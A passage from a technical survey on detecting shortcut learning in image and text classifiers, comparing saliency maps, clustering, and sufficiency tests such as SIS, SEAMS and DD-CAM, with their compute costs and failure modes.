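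Looking at maps by hand can fail even when the shortcut is visible. The neural network in the horse comparison had a shortcut of its own. To make photos square, the software had padded their borders, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected maps from all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it with a procedure called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy):

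1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
3. Look at a few images from each group, and ask whether the group reflects a sensible way of recognising the class.

SpRAy sorted the older classifier's horse photos into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photos, tags in wide photos, and surroundings such as wooden hurdles. For aeroplanes, it separated out the photos in which the network used the padding. When the researchers changed how the software padded the images, the network's output changed strongly.

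SpRAy needs only one quickly computed map per image, so most of the work is human inspection, which it reduces from thousands of maps to a few groups. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that a person still has to decide whether an unusual group reflects a valid feature or a spurious one. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy with little data and very strong shortcuts, the conditions where developers would most want to use it. It performed poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. For example, if nearly every horse photo has a tag, the few without one may be too rare to form a group.

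*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) used explanations based on LRP to find further shortcuts in models trained without labels, including foundation models that other developers build classifiers on. For chest X-rays, *RoentMod* (2025) says that saliency maps have exposed visible shortcuts, but that experts have to review large sets of maps to find them.

We can't tell from these successes how often maps work, because researchers publish the shortcuts they find and can't list the ones they overlooked. All of these successes included a follow-up test. *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (2026) also used one, on video. It reviewed the maps of 20 clips for regions that were often bright, then blurred the suspected region throughout the test set. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points more than on a second blurred version of the test set, which suggests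 that the model needed the region. The paper still doesn't rule out a shortcut, since the maps for three-point shots also faintly marked the crowd.

### When the shortcut is not in the picture

A saliency map can't mark a shortcut that the input doesn't contain. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) added a red square to the corner of every training photo of a sheep, left the photos of cows alone, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell the two apart. The network learned to associate the red square with sheep, and often classified sheep without the square as cows.

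Grad-CAM's map of such a mistake mainly marked the sheep. That isn't an error in Grad-CAM, because the sheep was the evidence available to the network. But a developer who saw this map would think the network had used the right part of the image and misclassified it, and might respond by collecting more photos of unusual sheep. This matters in practice because many developers start from errors, and an error may be exactly the case in which the shortcut is absent.

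Bacha and George traced the mistake back to the training data instead. For the test photo and each training photo, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and measured how closely the two gradients pointed in the same direction:

*S* = cos(∇_θ *L*(test photo), ∇_θ *L*(training photo)).

If *S* is large and positive, a small training step on the training photo would also reduce the loss on the test photo. The most influential training photos were of sheep with red squares. The gradient of *S* with respect to the pixels of such a photo gives a saliency map of that photo, and this map marked the red square.

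This needs a forward and a backward pass for every training photo, so a training set of 10,000 photos takes about as much compute as 10,000 gradient maps, plus the maps for the few top-ranked photos. That is a lot of compute for one prediction, but it is feasible. The sheep example is only an illustration. In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of photos, one more training step lowered the loss on the test photo more when it used the highest-scoring 20 percent of training pixels than when it used a random 20 percent.

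Learned explainers, which are networks trained to predict a saliency map directly, are very fast but have a related weakness. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes an explainer trained on an ordinary vision transformer. The researchers then gave the transformer a shortcut by adding a white circle to every training photo of sunglasses. At first the explainer's map still showed features typical of the class. It shifted to the circle only over several rounds of refinement with gradients from the altered transformer. A developer who retrains a model but keeps the old explainer could therefore miss a new bug.

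### Planted words in text

Text classifiers allow a cleaner test, because a shortcut can be a single word and it is easy to check whether a map puts that word at the top. For example, sentiment classifiers have learned to ignore most of a film review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted three kinds of artificial shortcut in three datasets of film reviews and online comments: a made-up token that determines the label, a token that determines it only if another special token is also present, and a pair of tokens whose order determines it.

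The networks learned these rules almost perfectly. On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, they were right at least 99.7 percent of the time, while networks trained on the original data were right half the time. The researchers then measured precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranked at the top. They tested BERT, a transformer from 2018, and an LSTM, an older design that processes a text one word at a time. The table averages the precision scores over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, using the best of the tested settings for IG and LIME.

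| Method | Cost in forward passes | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Input times gradient | 3 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| IG, 100 steps | 300 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 3,000 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

On BERT, the method that took the least computation was by far the best. On the LSTM, the same method came last, and input times gradient did well, though it had done very badly on BERT. LIME was the most consistent, but it took a thousand times as much computation as the gradient. Raising the number of IG steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

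Small choices in the code mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a token is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of its embedding, and the software has to turn the list into one score. The figures above use the L2 norm, √(Σ *g_i*²). When Bastings and colleagues used the average, precision on BERT fell from 0.98 to about 0.42, probably because positive and negative numbers cancelled out. They think this explains why another group, which also used the average, had found a planted word only 12 to 13 percent of the time.

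A method that found a simple shortcut could still do poorly on a harder one. On the LSTM, input times gradient found the single token in film reviews every time, but its precision was only 0.35 in the longer reviews when the label depended on two tokens together.

These results come from one training run of each network, on yes-or-no tasks in English, and both network designs are now old. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) also objects that planted-word tests like this cover only extreme cases. A made-up token that determines the label every time is easier to find than an actor's name that makes a good review slightly more likely. The ranking of methods may not carry over to current models, but a developer can still use the same procedure by planting a word, training a copy of the model, and checking which method finds the word before trusting any of them on the real model.

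### Verdicts by type of bug

The verdicts below are for cheap maps in general, and a particular method can do better or worse.

| Bug | What a cheap map does | Main evidence from | A further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible shortcut that the developer suspects | Usually reveals it | 2019–2022 | Add or remove it and count the changed labels |
| Visible shortcut that nobody suspects | Sometimes reveals it | 2019, 2022 | Compare two models, or cluster the maps |
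| Visible tag that the model ignores | Often marks it anyway | 2022 | Add or remove it and count the changed labels |
| Diffuse shortcut, such as a blurred background | Usually misses it | 2022 | Apply the suspected change to many images |
| Shortcut missing from the image in question | Misses it | 2025 | Trace the error to training images |
| Shortcut word in a text | Reveals it if the method suits the architecture | 2021 | Plant a word and test the method first |
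| Wrong training labels | Misses them | 2020 | Rank the training examples by influence |
| Unfamiliar kind of input | Can look normal | 2020 | Check the predicted labels on a sample |
| Reset weights | Depends heavily on the method | 2018–2020 | Measure accuracy |

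## Testing whether the highlighted evidence is sufficient

Whenever researchers have confirmed a shortcut with a saliency map, they have also had to edit the image, by cutting out the tag or blurring the region, and run the model again. A sufficiency test is a systematic edit of this kind that masks everything except the highlighted evidence. The fastest version takes one forward pass, while an exhaustive search over the pixels of one photo would take more than a billion.

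### Keeping the top of the map

The cheapest test starts from a map the developer already has:

1. Rank the pixels by score.
2. Keep the top 5 percent and mask the rest.
3. Run the model once, and record the label and its confidence.
4. Repeat with the top 10, 20 and 40 percent.
5. Repeat with randomly chosen pixels in the same amounts, as a control.

With a plain gradient map, this takes 11 forward passes: three for the map, four for the tests and four for the controls. The controls show how much of the result comes from the choice of pixels. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) tested a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes. Given a carefully chosen 5 percent of the pixels, the network was right 95 percent of the time, about as often as with the full photos. Its accuracy was 10 percent, no better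 than guessing, when the 5 percent was chosen at random.

Fast saliency maps score very differently on this test. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the 10 percent of pixels that each method ranked highest and filled the rest with noisy blends of the surrounding colours. On a vision transformer, the average probability of the target class was 14 percent for SmoothGrad, 28 percent for input times gradient, 51 percent for IG and 56 percent for DAVE, a gradient method designed for transformers. The standard deviations were between 26 and 35 points, so a method's average is a poor guide to its result on any one photo. Which method scores higher can also depend on how many pixels are kept. On 100 of the photos, DAVE scored higher than IG when the test kept 10 percent of the pixels (61 against 56) but lower when it kept 20 percent (73 against 76).

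A finer version of the test adds pixels in ranked order until the network gives the original label again. Kelly and Chockler did this with Grad-CAM's ranking. On ResNet50, the label returned after an average of 2,561 pixels, about 5 percent of a 224-by-224-pixel photo. On Swin-T, a small transformer, it took 30,465 pixels, or 61 percent. A developer who saw a result like Swin-T's would know that Grad-CAM's map is a poor guide to sufficient evidence on that network.

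Bisection can find the smallest sufficient size in about 16 passes for a photo this large, but it assumes that the label stays once it has returned. The label may change again, as it did when restoring 20 more pixels changed the ladybug photo's label to newt, so it is safer to test a few larger sizes too.

The developer also has to decide what counts as the same decision. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 labels a photo "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6, and a small set of pixels keeps the label with a confidence of only 0.04. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) also notes that sufficient sets found this way can produce very low confidence. If the bug is an overconfident mistake, requiring, say, 90 percent of the original confidence makes more sense than requiring only the same label.

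When the label changes, the cause is unclear. The evidence may be spread across the photo, or the map may have ranked the pixels badly. A small sufficient set of pixels may still exist, but finding it requires a search.

### Removing pixels from the whole photo

A saliency score describes a pixel while the rest of the photo is present. Once half the photo is masked, a different pixel may matter most. Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), the method of Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, deals with this by working out the ranking again after every removal:

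1. Start with the whole photo, and choose a confidence threshold.
2. Mask each remaining pixel on its own and run the model. Permanently mask the one whose loss leaves the confidence highest.
3. Repeat until every pixel is masked, and record the order.
4. Restore the pixels in reverse order, the last one masked first, until the confidence reaches the threshold. The restored pixels are the sufficient set.
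5. Mask that set in the original photo and search again, until what remains can no longer reach the threshold.

Carter, Mueller and colleagues advise against stopping pixel removal as soon as the confidence falls below the threshold. Stopping then would be quicker, but the confidence can dip and then recover, so removing more pixels may leave a much smaller sufficient set.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that masking any one of its pixels drops the confidence below the threshold. Suppose the final set has 40 pixels. When the search reached those 40, it tried masking each of them and removed the one that left the confidence highest. That confidence must have been below the threshold, because otherwise the final set would have had 39 pixels or fewer. Masking any of the other pixels left the confidence at least as low.

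For an image with *p* pixels, step 2 takes *p* forward passes the first time, *p* − 1 the next time, and so on, for a total of *p*(*p* + 1)/2. A 224 by 224 photo has 50,176 pixels, so finding one sufficient set takes about 1.26 billion passes, or more than two weeks at 1,000 passes per second. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, so the total is about 525,000 passes, and Carter, Jain and colleagues report 30 to 60 seconds per image.

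Batched Gradient SIS is designed for larger photos. One backward pass estimates how masking each pixel would change the confidence. The method then masks the *k* pixels whose masking should reduce the confidence least, and computes a new gradient. This takes about *p*/*k* gradient evaluations. With *k* = 100, a photo with 50,176 pixels needs 502 gradient evaluations, which take about as much compute as 1,500 forward passes, plus at most 502 forward passes to restore the pixels. The total is only about three times the compute of IG with 200 steps.

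The faster search still guarantees a sufficient set, because it runs the model on the final set. But that set may be larger than the one the exact search would find, and the proof of 1-minimality no longer applies, because the gradient is only an estimate and the search adds and removes hundreds of pixels at a time.

The results can help with debugging. For photos that Inception v3 classified with at least 90 percent confidence, 9 percent of the pixels were enough, on average, to keep its confidence at or above that level. Many of those pixels were outside the object. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. Across 1,000 photos, they clustered along the borders.

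Some of that clustering may come from the search method. On CIFAR-10, the batched search found sets with more edge pixels than the exact search did, and one network's apparent preference for the bottom border came from how the code broke ties. The border pixels are sufficient in these photos, but other sets may be too, and the search method determines which sets a developer sees.

Using larger units also saves computation. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) divides the photo into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and blurs the ones it leaves out. It uses beam search, which keeps several promising sets at each step and therefore often finds more than one explanation. With 50 superpixels, even exact SIS would take only 1,275 passes. But a small tag may share a superpixel with part of the object, and then the test can't separate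 them.

### Optimising a mask

SIS decides whether each pixel stays or goes. Mask optimisation lets every pixel be partly visible and adjusts all of them together by gradient descent. In SEAMS, which Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, each pixel has an adjustable number, and a smooth function turns it into a positive weight *u*. The visibility of the pixel is then

*M* = *α* × *u* / mean(*u*), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

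where *α* is a budget for the average visibility. Take four pixels and a budget of 0.25. If all the weights are equal, each pixel is 25 percent visible. If the weights are 9, 1, 1 and 1, their mean is 3, so the first pixel becomes 75 percent visible and the others about 8 percent. A pixel can gain visibility only at the expense of the rest, which pushes most values close to 0 or 1.

In each iteration, SEAMS fills the hidden parts of the photo with altered content from the same photo. It then slightly crops, rotates or recolours the result and runs the model on it. SEAMS minimises the squared change in the model's output plus a penalty of 2*α*, which shrinks the mask as far as possible without disturbing the output. The standard setting is 2,000 iterations, each with four differently filled versions of the photo, for a total of 8,000 forward and backward passes. This takes about 40 seconds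 per photo on a consumer graphics card.

Much shorter runs may be enough. Trędowicz and colleagues compared several run lengths on 100 photos, using a variant with 12 passes per iteration. The last two columns give the average class probability when the test keeps only the highest-ranked pixels.

| Method | Forward and backward passes | Seconds per photo | Top 10% kept | Top 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
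| IG | not given | 1.2 | 56% | 76% |
| SEAMS, 50 iterations | 600 | 4.9 | 80% | 83% |
| SEAMS, 200 iterations | 2,400 | 20.0 | 80% | 83% |
| SEAMS, 500 iterations | 6,000 | 49.4 | 73% | 80% |

The longest run did worse on this test than the shortest. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that more iterations make the mask sparser, so it ranks fewer pixels, while the test always keeps a fixed share. SEAMS also has an advantage over IG here because it searches for pixels that preserve the output, which is what the test measures. The test fills the gaps differently from SEAMS, which makes the comparison fairer. Developers can find much better evidence with five seconds of optimisation than with a one-second map.

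Unlike SIS, SEAMS does not guarantee that every pixel it keeps is needed. Its masks also vary with the random seed. The overlap between two masks can be measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Masks from different seeds on the same network had an IoU of about 0.6, so a mask's exact outline is not very reliable. Masks for the same photo from a transformer and a convolutional network had an IoU of only 0.13, so a developer who switches to a new architecture will probably need to repeat the test.

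### Delta debugging

Software engineers use delta debugging to shrink an input that crashes a program. The method removes large chunks first and tries smaller ones only when no large chunk can be removed. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes an 896-line web page that crashed a browser when printed. Delta debugging reduced the page to a single line in 57 automatic tests.

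DD-CAM (Khadka et al., February 2026) tests sufficiency using a network's internal units. In a convolutional network the units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, and in a vision transformer they are the 196 patch tokens that enter the last block. Each test sets some units to zero and checks whether the top label stays the same. The earlier layers run only once, because their output doesn't change.

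Khadka and colleagues illustrate the search with eight units, of which units 2 and 4 are required:

| Test | Units left | Units masked | Label | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | changes | try the other half |
| 2 | 1 to 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | stays | discard 5 to 8 |
| 3 | 1 to 4 | 1, 2 | changes | try the other half |
| 4 | 1 to 4 | 3, 4 | changes | split into single units |
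| 5 | 1 to 4 | 1 | stays | discard 1 |
| 6 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | changes | try the other part |
| 7 | 2, 3, 4 | 4 | changes | split into single units |
| 8 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | changes | try the next unit |
| 9 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | stays | discard 3 |
| 10 | 2, 4 | 2 | changes | try the other unit |
| 11 | 2, 4 | 4 | changes | stop |

The last two tests show that {2, 4} is 1-minimal, because masking either unit changes the label. Tests 8 and 10 repeat earlier ones (test 8 leaves units 3 and 4 active, as test 3 did), so a program that stores its results needs only nine runs. Testing the units one by one would take about ten, so grouping reduces the number of runs only slightly in this small example. It helps much more with hundreds of units, most of them unnecessary. In the worst case, the number of tests still grows with the square of the number of units, so 196 patch tokens could require roughly 38,000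 runs of the last block.

The original delta debugging algorithm assumes monotonicity, meaning that if a set reproduces the failure, so does every larger set that contains it. It also assumes that the failure has a single cause, so that if two sets each reproduce it, the elements they share do too (Tao and Xue, 2025, *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*). Neither assumption holds for image classifiers. The search still ends with a 1-minimal set, because it tests removing each remaining unit before it stops, but which set it finds can depend on the order of the units.

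In the invented bird photo, a search that masks the bird first returns {sky}, while one that masks the sky first returns {bird} and misses the shortcut. SIS would find both sets, because it masks the first set it finds and searches again. A developer who uses delta debugging to look for shortcuts can do the same, or shuffle the units and rerun the search.

After DD-CAM finds its set of units, it masks each one in turn, measures how far the class logit falls, and uses these drops as weights to combine the units into a heat map. In a convolutional network, the units are feature maps that each cover the whole photo. The test was run on this set of feature maps, and nobody has tested whether the heat map's bright pixels alone preserve the label.

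### What the slower search gains

To compare heat maps, Khadka and colleagues used 2,000 ImageNet photos and a combined score called ADCC, which Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, introduced. It has three components, each scaled from 0 to 1:

- **Average drop** is the share of the model's confidence that disappears when the heat map dims the photo, leaving bright areas visible and dark areas black.
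- **Coherency** is the correlation between the heat map of the original photo and the heat map of the dimmed one.
- **Complexity** is the average brightness of the heat map, so a map that marks less of the photo scores lower.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − average drop:

ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)].

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its components is low. The table gives ADCC, with seconds per photo in brackets. Score-CAM weights each feature map by the model's confidence when that map masks the photo. Recipro-CAM is a fast method that uses no gradients.

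| Networks | Grad-CAM | Recipro-CAM | Score-CAM | DD-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear head | 0.801 (0.024) | 0.765 (0.015) | 0.794 (1.65) | 0.809 (1.54) |
| Convolutional, non-linear head | 0.744 (0.011) | 0.775 (0.018) | 0.774 (1.21) | 0.787 (1.83) |
| Vision transformers | 0.172 (0.042) | 0.689 (0.070) | 0.810 (4.09) | 0.799 (1.93) |

The head is the part of the network after the last convolutional layer. A linear head, as in ResNet-50, averages each feature map and adds up the averages using fixed weights. On networks with linear heads, DD-CAM leads Grad-CAM by 0.008 but takes about 64 times as long.

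A gap that small probably means nothing. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) gave all but two pixels the same half brightness and found that this useless map had an ADCC comparable to those of real methods. A uniform map at half brightness has a complexity of 0.5. If dimming the photo evenly doesn't lower the model's confidence and the coherency is perfect, the ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, which is higher than Grad-CAM's score on the networks with non-linear heads.

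Vision transformers lost an average of 79 percent of their confidence when Grad-CAM's heat map was used to dim the photo, compared with 8 percent for DD-CAM. The gap is large enough that developers shouldn't rely on this version of Grad-CAM for transformers.

Despite this failure, the developer may not need a slow search. Recipro-CAM closes more than four-fifths of the gap in about 1/27 of DD-CAM's time. It loses points mainly because its maps are broad, with a complexity of 0.54 against DD-CAM's 0.20. Masking the highlighted area reduces the model's confidence almost equally for Recipro-CAM (0.395) and DD-CAM (0.398), but by only 0.115 for Grad-CAM. This separate measure matters because a blank grey map might score above 0.689 on ADCC but would do badly on masking. Recipro-CAM's broad maps do seem to cover the evidence that the model uses. DD-CAM adds a tighter outline and a tested set of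 units.

Score-CAM's small lead over DD-CAM on transformers is doubtful. The average of harmonic means can't exceed the harmonic mean of the averages, so Score-CAM's published components limit its ADCC to 0.802, but its published score is 0.810. Layer-CAM, another method tested, has a larger discrepancy, with a published score of 0.183 and a limit of 0.141. The transformer scores may therefore be off by a few hundredths, which is far less than the 0.63 gap between Grad-CAM and DD-CAM.

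### Agreement with radiologists

Khadka and colleagues also ran the methods on 1,000 chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of disease. The regions DD-CAM highlighted had an average IoU of 0.263 with the boxes. Recipro-CAM was next best at 0.181, and Grad-CAM scored 0.060. About 31 percent of the area that DD-CAM highlighted was inside a box, compared with 9 percent for Grad-CAM.

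These results measure localisation, a form of plausibility. They show how closely the map matches where a radiologist looks, not how closely it matches what the network uses. In an example from Domeniconi and colleagues, a network recognises tumours by a small cross at the bottom of every X-ray that shows a tumour. A faithful map of this network marks the cross and has an IoU of zero with the tumour.

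Localisation can test faithfulness only when there is independent evidence of what the network uses. Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose by placing geometric shapes on busy illustrated backgrounds, with the same range of backgrounds for every class. A network that names the shapes correctly 99 percent of the time must be using the shapes, so a map that marks the background is wrong. Nobody has established what the chest X-ray network uses. DD-CAM's higher overlap might mean that the network relies on the disease and DD-CAM shows this best, but a network that relied partly on hospital markers could produce the same figures.

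### When one pass is not enough

Khadka and colleagues use a shortened search for networks with linear heads. Each feature map in these networks contributes to the class score independently of the others, so they test each map only once and discard it if the label stays the same without it. They state that this guarantees 1-minimality, as the full search does.

A small example shows that it doesn't. Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and three units contribute +1, +2 and −2 to the predicted class's lead over the other. The label holds while the lead is positive. With all three units active, the lead is 1.

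| Unit tested | Lead without it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | keep |
| +2 | 1 − 2 = −1 | keep |
| −2 | 1 + 2 = 3 | discard |

The pass leaves the first two units. Either one alone would be enough (the second gives a lead of 2), so the set is not 1-minimal. Both were needed only while the −2 was present, and the pass did not test them again after discarding it.

One pass would be enough if no unit contributed negatively to any lead. Discarding a unit could then never raise a lead, so a unit that was needed once would stay needed. But linear heads allow negative contributions. For example, a feature map that responds to feathers may raise the score for "sparrow" more than the score for "dog" but less than the score for "finch", so it increases sparrow's lead over dog and reduces its lead over finch. With a thousand classes, the label depends on 999 such leads.

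*OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) also searches for minimal sets of units below a linear layer, but it avoids the problem with a stricter definition of sufficiency. Unselected units may take any value in their ranges, and the label must stay the same even in the worst case, so selecting a unit can never reduce the lead. If each unit in the example can vary between zero and its current value, the set of +1 and +2, which was not minimal under the earlier definition, is minimal under this one, because the unselected −2 could keep its full value and cancel the +2.

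With DD-CAM's own definition, the remedy is to repeat the pass until it discards nothing. In the example, the second pass discards the +1, because masking it still leaves a lead of 2, and keeps the +2, which is needed. A third pass confirms the result, for six tests in all. SIS also takes six tests here. It masks the −2 first and the +1 next, so it too ends with the +2. In ResNet-50, which has 2,048 feature maps in its last layer, the first pass takes 2,048 tests of the head, and each later pass takes one test per remaining unit.

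The error doesn't affect DD-CAM's results on transformers or on networks with non-linear heads, where the full search tests every remaining unit before it stops. It also doesn't change the ADCC scores for linear heads, since those were measured on the maps themselves. But on a ResNet-50, a developer who assumes that every unit in the published method's set is necessary to it may investigate a feature that the decision doesn't need.

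## What a passed sufficiency test does and does not show

If a developer masks all but 40 pixels of a photo and the network still gives the same label, those 40 pixels are enough to produce the label when combined with whatever filled the masked area. The developer needs separate evidence to show that they would be enough with a different fill, or that the network relies on them when it is given the whole photo.

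### What goes in the gaps

Suppose a network answers "horse" whenever *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ is at least 2, and all three inputs equal 1. The number of inputs that are enough depends on the value that replaces the others:

| Replacement value | Sum with one input kept | Sum with two inputs kept | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | two inputs |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | one input |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | all three inputs |

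No row is more correct than the others. A filling of 0.5 supplies part of the evidence for the label, and a filling of −1 counts against it.

With photos, too, the result of a sufficiency test depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Blur removes fine detail but keeps colours, so the network may still recognise a blurred sky. Zeros appear as flat black or grey, depending on the preprocessing, and a patch with sharp edges can look like an object. Content from another photo looks natural but may contain evidence for a different class. The same kept pixels can therefore pass the test when the rest of the image is blurred and fail when it is filled from another photo.

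When Carter and colleagues introduced SIS, they compared several ways to fill in masked features. Average values changed the predictions about as much as values sampled from the data did, while zeros changed them more. If a fully masked input already gets the label with enough confidence, SIS returns no set, because any set would pass. Checking for this takes one forward pass and is worth doing before any sufficiency test.

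Masked photos are also unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may fall because the image is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much this matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in the order of each map's scores and averaged the model's confidence throughout. A lower average means the map ranked the patches the model needed near the top.

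They removed patches in four ways. Two used black and white values far outside the range of any scan, and one used the scan's own minimum intensity. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch.

| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Scan's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
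| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random order does about as well as any map, presumably because a few black patches disrupt the model wherever they are. A developer who used only black patches would conclude that none of the maps worked. But with attention masking, Grad-CAM beats the random order by a wide margin.

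Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of methods changes with the filling, but this table is weak evidence for that. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout differ by at most 0.010 when they swap first place, which is well within the uncertainty, and the other two methods keep their order throughout. The table shows more clearly that the filling can determine whether the maps seem to work at all.

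### Faithfulness scores that disagree

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found larger disagreements in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They tested the scores themselves, using one network, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photos, four saliency methods and an edge detector. In one test, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels first, so the network's confidence should fall quickly if the map is good. In the other, they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels first, so confidence should fall slowly if the map is good.

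In the first test, input times gradient did best when the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP did best when it was random colours. The order was nearly reversed in the second test, where edge detection and DeepTaylor did best and input times gradient did worst. An edge detector has no access to the network, so its success shows a flaw in the test. The detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting those areas with an average colour removes little information.

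The two tests also tended to give conflicting results for individual photos. A good map should produce a large fall in confidence in the first test and a small one in the second. But for every method, photos with a larger fall in one test tended to have a larger fall in the other, with a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP. This is probably because the network loses confidence quickly on some photos whichever pixels change. If so, the scores partly measure the photo instead of the map.

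Tomsett and colleagues then asked whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every photo. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings that agree no more than they would by chance. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to which map to trust for the photo a developer is debugging. They tested one small network and claim only that such scores can be unreliable.

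Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, while a plain attention map is the same for every class. To compare them fairly in the more recent breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all the classes. Its score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which moved it from joint first among the class-specific methods to last among those that ignore the class. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage in the usual comparison therefore comes from its maps being class-specific.

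### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to repeat the test with several fillings. Testing with average colour, blur and two unrelated photos takes four forward passes instead of one, and a set that passes all four tests is much better supported. If the results differ, the developer learns that the result depends on the filling, but not which result to believe. Searching for a set that passes with every filling multiplies the computation needed for the whole search.

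Retraining on masked images makes them familiar to the network. Hooker and colleagues proposed a test that does this in 2019, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). As Tomsett and colleagues describe it, the tester computes a map for every training image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, and trains a new network with the same design and starting weights. If the maps found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. Poolpol and colleagues note that several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking on this test.

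ROAR needs a new training run for each amount of removal, and it evaluates an explanation method as a whole, so it can't check a single map. It also tests a different network from the one with the bug. If photos contain the same evidence twice, the new network can learn to use the remaining copy, and its accuracy will hardly fall even if the maps correctly marked what the old network used.

Masking internal activations requires no retraining, and attention masking avoids having to choose a fill colour. But if a transformer was always given every patch in training, inputs with missing patches may also differ from its training data. Masking may also happen too late to remove all the evidence from a region. DD-CAM sets patch tokens to zero just before the last block, after earlier blocks have mixed information between patches. By then, the bird's token may contain information about the sky,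 which remains when the sky's tokens are removed.

### The sets that a search leaves out

Even with an ideal filling, a sufficient set shows only one way of reaching the decision. In the invented bird photo, {bird} passes every test even though the network would also label an empty sky "bird". SIS reduces the risk of missing other routes to the decision by looking for further sufficient sets. In one beer review that a model rated positive for aroma, Carter and colleagues found three separate groups of words, each enough for the rating.

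The SIS paper proves that the decision changes once all the sets in the collection are masked. Its conclusion that the evidence responsible for the decision must lie inside the collection is too strong. In the "horse" example, when masked inputs are set to zero, any two of the three inputs are enough, so there are three sufficient sets. If SIS masks *x*₁ first, it returns {*x*₂, *x*₃} and then stops, because *x*₁ can't reach the threshold alone. Masking {*x*₂, *x*₃} does change the decision, as the paper proves, but *x*₁ is left out of the collection even though it contributes exactly as much as each of the other two inputs.

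The search misses such sets because it looks only for sets that do not overlap. It could also miss a shortcut that the network uses together with part of the object. A sufficient set that omits a hospital tag is therefore not evidence that the network does not use the tag.

### Confident predictions from meaningless pixels

In the overinterpretation study, Carter and colleagues found that two other network designs, like the ResNet18, needed only 5 percent of each CIFAR-10 photo's pixels. All three were on average 1 to 4 percentage points more confident about these remnants than about full photos. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the remnants were right 19 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for people looking at full photos. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to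 people.

They regard this as a defect that networks learn from flawed datasets, but it could also be an artefact of masking. The search runs the network hundreds of thousands of times per image and keeps whichever masked version gives the highest confidence. It may therefore find combinations of pixels that exploit the network's odd behaviour on unfamiliar images, even if those pixels play no special part in its decisions about ordinary photos.

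Carter and colleagues' main evidence against the artefact reading comes from retraining. They trained new networks on the remnants alone, so that masked images were no longer unfamiliar, and tested them on remnants of new photos:

| Images used for training and testing | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full photos | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
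| Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The result held when one network design selected the pixels and another was trained on them. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4 percent accuracy when trained on a selected 10 percent of the pixels, compared with 77.5 percent when trained on full photos.

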